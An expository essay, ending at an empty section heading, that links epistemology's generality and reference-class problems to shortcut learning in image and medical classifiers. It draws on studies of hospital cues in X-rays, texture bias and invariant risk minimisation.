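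Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no acceptable way of choosing among the possible descriptions of the process that produced a belief. They called this the generality problem. A solution would have to be principled, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and preserve the idea that justification depends on reliability. Without a solution, reliabilism doesn't determine whether a particular belief is justified.

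James Beebe replied in 2004 that the relevant judgements are those that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in the same kind of cognitive system. If some further factor affects reliability, Beebe divides the judgements by that factor, and continues until no such factor remains. In Henry's case, this would separate the façade district from the rest of the journey. But within the district, reliability also differs greatly between fields with real barns and fields with façades. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that Beebe's method either gives no definite answer or continues until each class contains only true or only false beliefs, in which case reliability is the same as truth.

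In 2006 Comesaña offered a different solution, which was to describe the process by the belief and the evidence it is based on. Henry's process would then be believing that something is a barn based on how it looks. Comesaña argued that any theory of justification has to say which evidence a belief is based on, so reliabilists have no special problem here. His proposal is a reasonable way to choose a row of the table, but it leaves the choice of column open. Taken literally, it also makes any belief in a mathematical theorem perfectly reliable, however bad the evidence, and this is the kind of case that led Goldman to look at causes.

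### When the reference class changes the verdict

Psychologists meet the same difficulty when they sample situations as Brunswik recommended. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, illustrate it with six objects, A to F, ordered from largest to smallest. Only A and C have a certain feature, which serves as a cue to larger size. Among all six objects, the cue distinguishes eight pairs and correctly identifies the larger object in seven, failing only for B and C. Among the three largest, it distinguishes only two pairs, A from B and C from B, and is correct only for the first. Its validity falls from 87.5% to 50%, although the objects have not changed.

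They found the same effect among the 65 West German cities from the overconfidence study. The football-team cue was right about 90% of the time among all 65 cities, but 65% of the time among the 16 with more than 300,000 inhabitants. The accuracy of the intercity railway station cue fell from 77% to 0%. The 0% may rest on very few pairs, if almost all of the largest cities had a station.

Hoffrage and Hertwig then tested whether the choice of class affects how overconfident people appear. Austrian students judged which of two US cities had more inhabitants. Ten students saw cities drawn at random from those with more than 200,000 people, and another ten saw cities drawn at random from those with more than 400,000.

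| Cities sampled | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 200,000 | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 |
| Above 400,000 | 73.6% | 61.5% | +12.1 |

Both samples were random, but students looked overconfident only on the second. They recognised more of the larger cities and felt surer of their answers, although recognising a name was a less valid cue among those cities. The groups were small, but another 40 students who judged pairs the researchers had selected showed a similar difference. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had found almost no overconfidence with randomly sampled questions, and this result shows that such a finding can depend on the population sampled. Hoffrage, a co-author of that earlier study, reports that the team did not know this when they designed it.

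Hoffrage and Hertwig do not claim to have a general solution. They compare the problem to an insurer's estimate of whether someone will die within ten years, which depends on whether the insurer groups people by age, occupation, diet or something else. Similarly, a random sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest. They suggest practical measures, such as using a small, complete class like all African states, or sampling daily life as Brunswik did. These measures help researchers find the environment that a particular person has adapted to, but they do not show which environment the person will be in next.

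### Information that holds within a region

Someone who relies on a fuel gauge faces the same question about environments. Fred Dretske's strict answer, from 1981, was that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is 1. A gauge's reading depends on its wiring as well as on the fuel, so it can meet this standard only if the wiring stays as it is. Dretske called such fixed background conditions channel conditions. If they could really vary, the reading does not carry the information, even when it happens to be right.

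Very few cues meet this standard. In orchard A, where 90% of red fruits are sweet, redness does not carry the information that a fruit is sweet. Ruth Millikan's 2004 account is less demanding. For her, natural signs are local. The correlation need only persist throughout some region for a reason, so that the cases an animal has already met are a guide to the next ones. The same tracks could then be a sign of one bird in one wood and of a different bird in another. An animal that uses such a sign has to stay within the right region or recognise when it has left.

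On Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, for one state to carry information about another, it needs only to change the other's probability within a region, and to do so for a single reason throughout. Redness carries information in both orchards, since it makes sweetness more likely in A and less likely in B. The shopper who buys from both also faces an overall correlation, but it is an average of two opposite correlations and has no single explanation. Shea's condition therefore gives a reason to treat the orchards as separate environments, which the 86% average does not.

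Neither Millikan nor Shea requires a cue to be right most of the time, so a cue can carry information and still be a poor basis for a decision. Their accounts also explain how an animal came to use a correlation better than they explain how it could tell that the correlation has ended. The road beside the creek lies outside the region where polarised light is a sign of water, but the mayfly cannot tell this from the light.

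### Choosing methods by their record

In their 2005 book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout ask which reasoning strategies people should adopt, rather than whether a particular belief is justified. Their theory, strategic reliabilism, recommends strategies that are reliable across a wide range of environments, do not take too much effort, and address significant problems. Because studies had found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as experts did, they advise people to use such formulas even when an expert's explanation sounds more convincing.

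This avoids part of the generality problem, because someone who follows a written rule has already specified the process. But a record still depends on the cases in it, and a different set of cases can reverse the ranking of two methods. Bullock and Todd describe students who ask a professor which of two universities' job offers to accept. One professor would judge 80% of all possible pairs of universities correctly, and another would judge 70% correctly. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and 20 of them account for 80% of the choices students face. If the first professor is wrong on exactly those 20, students who follow that professor's advice will choose correctly only 20% of the time. If the second is right on all 20 and on 50 of the other 80, students who follow the second professor's advice will choose correctly 92.5% of the time.

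The stakes also matter. A professor who is usually right but gives bad advice about the most important choices may do more harm than one who makes more mistakes about trivial ones. Bishop and Trout allow for this by considering significance, but their approach requires people to know which cases they will face and how much each one matters. People adopting a strategy for a new environment may know neither.

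Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations in 2018, calling their view computational reliabilism. A simulation can involve far more steps than anyone could check, so they argued that trust in its results should rest on evidence that the process is reliable. This evidence can come from testing the program and comparing its results with measurements, from checking that the results hold under different assumptions, from the track record of similar methods, and from expert knowledge. In 2021, Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the view to medical algorithms whose workings doctors cannot follow. They added that a doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's result is not yet justified in acting on it, because ethical questions remain.

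Defenders of computational reliabilism have a strong case that people need not follow every step of a process to trust it, since people trust their own eyesight without understanding every step of it. A program also has an exact description, so it is easier to specify which process is being tested than it is with human judgement. But the program's reliability still depends on its environment. Suppose a program identified barns from roadside photographs and was right 95.5% of the time over Henry's whole journey. Its developers could confirm that record on more photographs from the same roads, and find that its answers stay the same when the light and camera angle change. It would still be wrong about nine of every ten barn-like objects in the façade district. Expert knowledge is the most likely of the kinds of evidence Durán and Formanek list to reveal this in advance, provided an expert has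 heard about the façades.

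## Image and medical classifiers that learned the wrong cue, from 2015

The developers of a program like the barn detector don't tell it what a barn looks like. They collect photographs, have people label them, and let the program find a rule that fits the labels. Such a program, called a classifier, turns an input into an answer using adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for the weights that give the lowest average loss, a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, over n labelled examples:

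average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label and h(xᵢ) is the classifier's output. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. A neural network is a classifier with several layers of weights, often millions in total.

The formula for the average loss contains inputs and labels but nothing about why they go together, so training gives weight to any feature that lowers the loss. Suppose softness correctly predicts sweetness in 85% of the training fruit and colour does so in 95%. If a classifier can use only one of them, training will select colour, even if softness works in every orchard and colour works only in the one where the training fruit grew. Developers normally test a classifier on examples they held back from training, but if those come from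 the same orchard, the test will also show 95% accuracy.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the distinction formally. They split the input into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and compare how each relates to the target y:

- In training: P(y | z_core, z_spurious) ≠ P(y | z_core)
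- In use: P(y | z_core, z_spurious) = P(y | z_core)

For example, among equally soft fruits in the training data, the redder ones are more often sweet, but in use, redness doesn't help predict sweetness once softness is known. A classifier that relies on a cue like redness, written z_spurious, has learned a shortcut.

Core features are often hard to identify, but Tanaka and his co-authors studied a problem where they are clear. They trained a model to predict which of two search programs would find the better solution to a mathematical problem. Both programs only check which of two solutions scores higher, so stretching the scores without changing their order does not affect the programs. The model explained 85% of the variation in the results on ordinary test problems, but only 23% after the researchers stretched the scores. A model restricted to features that stretching does not change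 explained 45% in both cases. Much of the unrestricted model's apparent accuracy therefore came from information that did not affect the outcome.

This definition is narrower than most researchers' use of "spurious". If softness predicted sweetness perfectly in training, redness would add no information, so it would not count as spurious even if a classifier relied on it. A cue whose relationship to the target reverses in use may not count either, because it can still carry information. The looser description, a feature that predicts the target in training but not dependably in use, covers both cases.

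### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Whether a feature is spurious also depends on what people use the classifier for. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Two decades later, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explained why the project had rejected its most accurate method.

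The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 0.77. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

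The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the records would predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, these patients would lose the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

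The project's researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma but could not tell what else the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them see and change the weight for asthma. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 of the patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843) and also rated asthma as protective. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk too, and the researchers suspected these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care.

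The researchers avoided possible harm because nobody used the networks to treat patients. They inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern without inspecting the networks themselves. The inference is reasonable, since three other methods found the pattern in the same kind of data. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients already receive, and asthma is useful for that prediction.

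### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia records had 46 named features, so a doctor could notice that the effect of asthma looked wrong. An X-ray has thousands of pixels, and a network can use features in them that nobody has named. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia was common at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2% of images) but rare at the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) and in an Indiana hospital network (1.0%). The table shows the AUC on images not used in training.

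| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately. The combined score can be higher because nearly three-quarters of the comparisons behind it pair a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and a network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

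The researchers trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. Technicians place a metal marker in the corner of the image to show left and right, and its style differs between hospitals, but removing it would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished emergency department images from ward images without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

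Zech and colleagues tested whether networks used the hospital an image came from by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This experiment is the strongest evidence in the study, because the three original collections also differed in their patients and in how people or software had labelled the images.

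The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The combined network scored 0.815 there, higher than either network trained on one hospital, which suggests that the shortcut did not make it worse than the alternatives. So the main harm in that comparison was that a buyer relying on the 0.931 score would have expected too much.

### COVID-19 detectors

In the Mount Sinai and NIH data, the hospital was a strong but imperfect cue to pneumonia. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on data where the source of an image predicted the diagnosis perfectly, because all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors to find out what they learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020).

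DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. In their second dataset, both positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain, but from separate collections. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the dataset used in training, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset, so taking the images from one region had not prevented this drop.

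To find the cues the network used, they applied methods meant to highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer. These often pointed to the lungs, but also to the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size typically had far less effect. This test used only one pair of images, but it gives direct evidence that the marker influenced the answer, which highlighting alone does not.

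The researchers also considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy, so the networks' complexity is unlikely to explain it. The two datasets might have posed different tasks, because some patients in Valencia had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

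Testing at another hospital does not find every shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex in both datasets, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, using sex as a cue would raise their scores in both. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. Because hospitals everywhere use such tubes, the network might do well in external tests but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

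### Texture and shape in ordinary photographs

Texture is less obviously a wrong cue than a marker or a tube, because it belongs to the object itself. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, examined networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used software to give images the texture of a different object. When a cat's outline was filled with elephant skin, the network classified the image as "Indian elephant".

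The researchers showed such images to people and to four networks, then counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People followed the shape in 95.9% of these answers, compared with 17% to 43% for the networks. ResNet-50, a widely used network, followed the shape in 22%.

This experiment has the weakness that Brunswik saw in factorial designs, because cats with elephant skin don't occur outside the laboratory. In ordinary photographs, texture is a valid cue, and networks that relied on it classified new photographs well. The experiment therefore measures how much the networks used each cue (utilisation), not how often they were wrong in practice. It does predict that they will make more errors where texture is less reliable, such as in drawings or blurred images.

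Texture bias also depends on how developers train a network. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that training on random small crops of each photograph, a common practice, pushed networks towards texture. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a much larger network trained on about four billion images followed the shape in 87% of such answers. Later networks can come close to people on this measure, so the 2019 percentages don't describe networks in general.

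### Why a network may use a cue it does not need

In the COVID-19 datasets, the spurious cue predicted the labels better than the lungs did, so it is unsurprising that training selected it. Networks can also rely on a spurious cue when a core feature would be enough. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. Images in one class always paired a 0 with a car, and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck.

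Networks can learn to tell cars from trucks from photographs alone. Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that combined each photograph with a digit that also indicated the class. When they shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, but when they shuffled the photographs, it barely changed, so the networks had learned to use only the digit. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules first. They measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs. In some of their artificial datasets, networks used the simplest feature even though a more complex one predicted the labels better. The digits and photographs differ greatly in complexity, however, so the experiment does not show how strong the bias is when two features are about equally simple.

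Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which a core feature predicts every training label perfectly. They found that networks could still rely on a spurious feature because of statistical or geometric skew in the data.

Statistical skew has an effect because gradient descent takes a long time to stop using a feature that helped early on. Suppose softness and colour each have a value of +1 or −1, softness always matches sweetness, and colour matches it 90% of the time. The classifier adds softness times one weight to colour times another, and calls a fruit sweet if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero. In the first step, colour gains 80% as much weight as softness, because it is right for 90% of the fruit and wrong for 10%. Later, the exceptions stop colour's weight from growing,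 while softness continues to gain. With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 0.1, the weights develop as follows:

| Steps | Weight of softness | Weight of colour | Colour relative to softness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.17 |

The classifier classifies every training fruit correctly at all three points. But after 100 steps, a sweet green fruit that is only half as soft as usual scores 0.5 × 1.8 − 1.0 = −0.1, so it is classified as unsweet. After 1,000 steps, the same fruit scores 0.9. More training helps, but each further gain takes about ten times as long as the one before.

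Geometric skew has an effect even if training continues indefinitely. A large network can memorise individual examples, and in many settings gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the data. Suppose softness is a faint signal of +0.2 or −0.2, colour is +1 or −1, and each fruit has a unique blemish that the network can use to memorise it. The network must score each sweet fruit at least 1 and each unsweet fruit at most −1. Using softness alone takes a weight of 5, which is 25 when squared. Using colour takes a weight of 1, plus a weight of 2 on the blemish of each exception to correct its score. With m exceptions, the squared weights add up to 1 + 4m.

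Relying on colour and memorising the exceptions therefore takes smaller weights if there are at most five exceptions. The smallest possible weights combine both methods, but in a set of 100 fruits with up to five exceptions, colour still outweighs softness. The classifier then labels every training fruit correctly but mislabels a new fruit whose colour is misleading, because it has not memorised that fruit's blemish. Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis does not require the core feature to be faint. In their account, fitting more examples by the core feature requires larger weights, so a network can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for most examples and fitting only the exceptions in another way.

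### Features that predict well but break easily

Some features predict the label even in new photographs, but fail when someone changes the image slightly. In an adversarial example, a change too small for people to notice makes a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some of these errors come from patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in how networks fit their data.

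"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) uses labels y of +1 and −1 and defines a feature f as useful if its average agreement with the label, E[y·f(x)], is positive. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after the most damaging small change δ to each image, so that E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] is above zero. For example, if a feature agrees with the label by 0.3 on average, but a small change can always reduce that agreement by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2, and the feature is useful but not robustly useful.

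The researchers tested whether such features can support accurate predictions by altering photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. They changed each photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that people would still call a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The new network was right 63.3% of the time when they had picked the new classes at random and 43.7% when they had moved every class to the next in a fixed order, compared with 10% for guessing.

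The fixed-order version is better evidence. In the random version, a few pictures keep visible features that match their new labels. Gabriel Goh showed in a 2019 discussion in the journal *Distill* that these features could explain part of the random version's 63.3%, but not the fixed-order version's 43.7%. In the fixed-order version, the visible features consistently point to the wrong class, so the network must have learned from the small changes.

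In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing about ordinary photographs. This means some adversarial errors do not come from useful features, so Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, though it may still hold for other errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the fragile features lost most of their value for networks that learned without labels, while robust features remained useful. The fragile features may therefore depend on one way of training and contain less information about the objects themselves.

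Unlike a hospital marker, fragile features can remain valid at another hospital, as long as nobody tampers with the images. Testing on data from elsewhere might therefore not reveal them.

### How shortcuts form inside a network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined where in a network shortcuts arise. They trained networks on clean images and on the same images with an added cue, such as a faint digit in the corner that nearly always matched the label. They then combined layers trained on one kind of data with layers trained on the other, and measured errors on clean images.

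Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of clean images after training on clean data and 45% after training on data with the cue. Suppose also that the error is 30% when the early layers come from the clean-trained network and the later layers learn from data with the cue. The early layers trained with the cue then account for 15 of the 40 extra points, because they make the cue easy to use. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this spurious feature encoding. Now suppose the error is 15% when the early layers come from the network trained with the cue and the later layers learn from clean data. The 10 points above clean training are due to core feature forgetting, which means the early layers no longer pass on all the information needed to recognise the object.

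In experiments with four types of network and three image collections, no single block of layers could explain the loss of accuracy. The early layers did most of the encoding and the deeper layers most of the forgetting, though the pattern varied with the data and the type of network. Retraining a network's last layers to repair it cannot fully restore information that earlier layers have discarded. The researchers inserted or arranged the cues themselves, so the results may not carry over to shortcuts that occur naturally.

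The order in which a network is trained on reliable and unreliable cues also matters, but the effect can be short-lived. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added one of ten textures to ordinary photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object, which would happen 10% of the time by chance. They first trained simple classifiers on fixed descriptions of the images, mostly from existing networks.

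| Texture matched object in training | Correct when both match | Correct when they conflict | Chose the texture's class in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Accuracy on matching images rose as accuracy on conflicting images fell, so a developer who tested only on matching images would have chosen the classifier that did worst on conflicting ones. Most of that fall occurred when texture matched the label in every training image. When texture did not match the label in a quarter of the training images, the classifiers still recognised nearly half of the conflicting images. Blurring the images or degrading them in other ways did not help if texture still predicted the label.

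Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. After a first stage in which texture predicted the label no better than chance, the networks got 30.5% of the conflicting images right. One further pass through images with a highly predictive texture reduced this to 4.7%, and 48 passes reduced it to zero. Good early training delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it, so a developer who adapts an existing network to new data can introduce a new shortcut.

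A shortcut can also affect only part of an answer. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline birds in pictures and label each pixel as a land bird or a water bird. When the type of bird matched the background in 95% of the training pictures instead of half, one network still found most of the bird but more often labeled it to match the background. The share of bird pixels with the wrong bird label rose from 5.7% to 12.6%, while the share it mistook for background rose from 2.6% to 4.0%.

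These errors were partly detectable without the correct labels. The network tended to make more of them on pictures where it was less certain about the type of bird. This was possible because the pictures combined birds and backgrounds in ways that had been rare in training.

### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists possible shortcuts in medical data, including surgical ink on photographs of skin, chest drains, scanner manufacturers, patients' age, sex and race, and cues too subtle for people to see. Shortcuts also depend on how a dataset was curated. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 datasets with networks that received only one possible cue, such as sharpness or contrast. The networks could predict the diagnosis from these cues in a dataset assembled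 by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other cues, and one of them had supplied the positive images from Valencia.

Many current X-ray models learn to report several findings at once. If two conditions often appear in the same reports, a model can use signs of one as a cue to the other. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that alters real chest X-rays to test for this shortcut, and its results indicate that leading models of this type may rely on it.

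Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a broad collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reviews a test of 20 such models for microscope images of tissue. The test used 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres, and several models grouped the patches more strongly by centre than by biological type. When the testers made centre and diagnosis correlate in the training data, models in which information about the centre was more accessible tended to make more errors.

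The review cautions that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it for a diagnosis. In one study it describes, researchers removed most of this information from a model's description of tissue images. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the model's ability to recognise the disease in that test therefore did not depend on information about the hospital. Zech and colleagues' combined network might have failed such a test, since its high score came largely from the difference between hospitals.

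## Attempts to make learned systems rely on stable relations, from 2016

Removing information about the hospital from a finished model helps only if someone already suspects that the hospital is a misleading cue. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to train classifiers to find dependable cues without anyone specifying them in advance. The data limits all of these methods.

Suppose the training data comes from an orchard where every soft fruit is red and every hard one is green. The rules "soft means sweet" and "red means sweet" then give the same answer for every training fruit, so they have the same loss. They give different answers only for soft green fruit and hard red fruit. The orchard grows neither, so testing on its fruit or adding more of it to the training data can't separate the rules. Training will still settle on one rule or a mixture, often the simpler rule, but nothing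 in the data supports that choice over the other.

The same situation can arise with text. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) creates it by adding an irrelevant pattern to every correct answer and no incorrect one.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training environment. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast an infected person infects others and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. Infections double about every three and a half days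 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The copies averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its score on the pixelated ones.

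The researchers found a similar pattern in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. The networks' AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Small samples increase such variation, and that camera type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. There was still a difference in a statistical test that accounted for the sample sizes.

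D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from cases where the misleading cue improves accuracy in training, as asthma did in the pneumonia records. When a procedure is underspecified, a classifier that uses the right cue may score just as well as one that doesn't. Developers could then choose the better one without losing accuracy, but only if they test the candidates on more than additional data of the same kind.

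The additional information could come from a second orchard that grows soft green fruit, from an experimenter dyeing some of the fruit, or from a botanist's assumption that colour depends on the variety. Most methods developed since 2016 combine data from several environments with an assumption about what stays the same between them.

### Searching for causes that predict equally well everywhere

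Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which a statistics journal published in 2016, start from a property of causes. If someone knows all the direct causes of a target, the relation between those causes and the target should stay the same when other things in the system change. Their method tests every set of candidate variables for this property:

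1. Use the set to predict the target in all environments.
2. Reject the set if the prediction errors are distributed differently in different environments.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

Suppose sunlight makes fruit sweeter and sweet fruit attracts wasps. One orchard is sunnier than another and has wasp traps. The method tests which sets of variables predict sweetness the same way in both orchards. Using no variables fails because the fruit is sweeter in the sunny orchard. Using wasps, with or without sunlight, fails because equally sweet fruit attracts fewer wasps where there are traps. Sunlight alone passes, so the method reports it as a cause of sweetness.

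If the two orchards had been identical, every set would have passed, including the empty one, and the method would have reported no causes. This caution is its main strength, because it lets a researcher limit the chance of reporting any false cause to, say, 5% when the method's assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that nothing changes the target except through its causes. Injecting sugar into the fruit in one orchard would violate it.

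Peters and colleagues tested the method on yeast, using measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They used it to predict which genes affect which others, then checked the predictions against deletions they had kept out of the analysis. Six of its eight predictions (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guesses. None of the alternative methods got more than two of its top eight right. Eight predictions is a small sample, however, and with a less strict setting, nine of 21 were correct.

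The method needs a list of meaningful variables, such as genes, but a photograph has only pixels, and no single pixel causes a person to label the animal in it a cow.

### Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to extend the idea to images. They wanted a network to construct its own features such that one classifier using those features would be the best possible in every training environment. The practical version of the method, usually called IRM, minimises the following sum:

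Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the network's output, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that rescales the output. If making the output slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, and the network incurs a penalty. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Their best-known test is to tell handwritten low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a system that recognised every digit would match the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

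A simplified version shows how the penalty works. The label is +1 or −1, each rule outputs a number with the sign its cue indicates, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and the label. The best output size for shape is 0.5 in both environments. For colour it is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, so an output of size 0.7 is too large for the first and too small for the second.

| Rule | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Penalty before weighting | Total with λ = 20 |
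|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, output 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Colour, output 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 1.80 |
| No cue, output 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Without the penalty, colour has by far the lowest total of the three, 1.02, but adding the penalty makes shape the lowest. Ignoring both cues also avoids the penalty, but the loss is then too high.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained real networks on the images and compared them with a network that saw the digits only in grey.

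| Training | Correct in training environments | Correct in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM removed most of the dependence on colour, even though nobody had specified colour as the problem. But the ordinary network scored almost 17 points higher in the training environments, so a developer who looked only at those would have preferred it.

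Definitions of stability also differ. IRM requires the probability of the label given the feature to stay the same. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) instead requires the distribution of the feature given the label to stay the same. The red fruit at the start of the season meets the second condition but fails IRM's, because only the base rate of sweet fruit had changed.

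### Where invariance training fails

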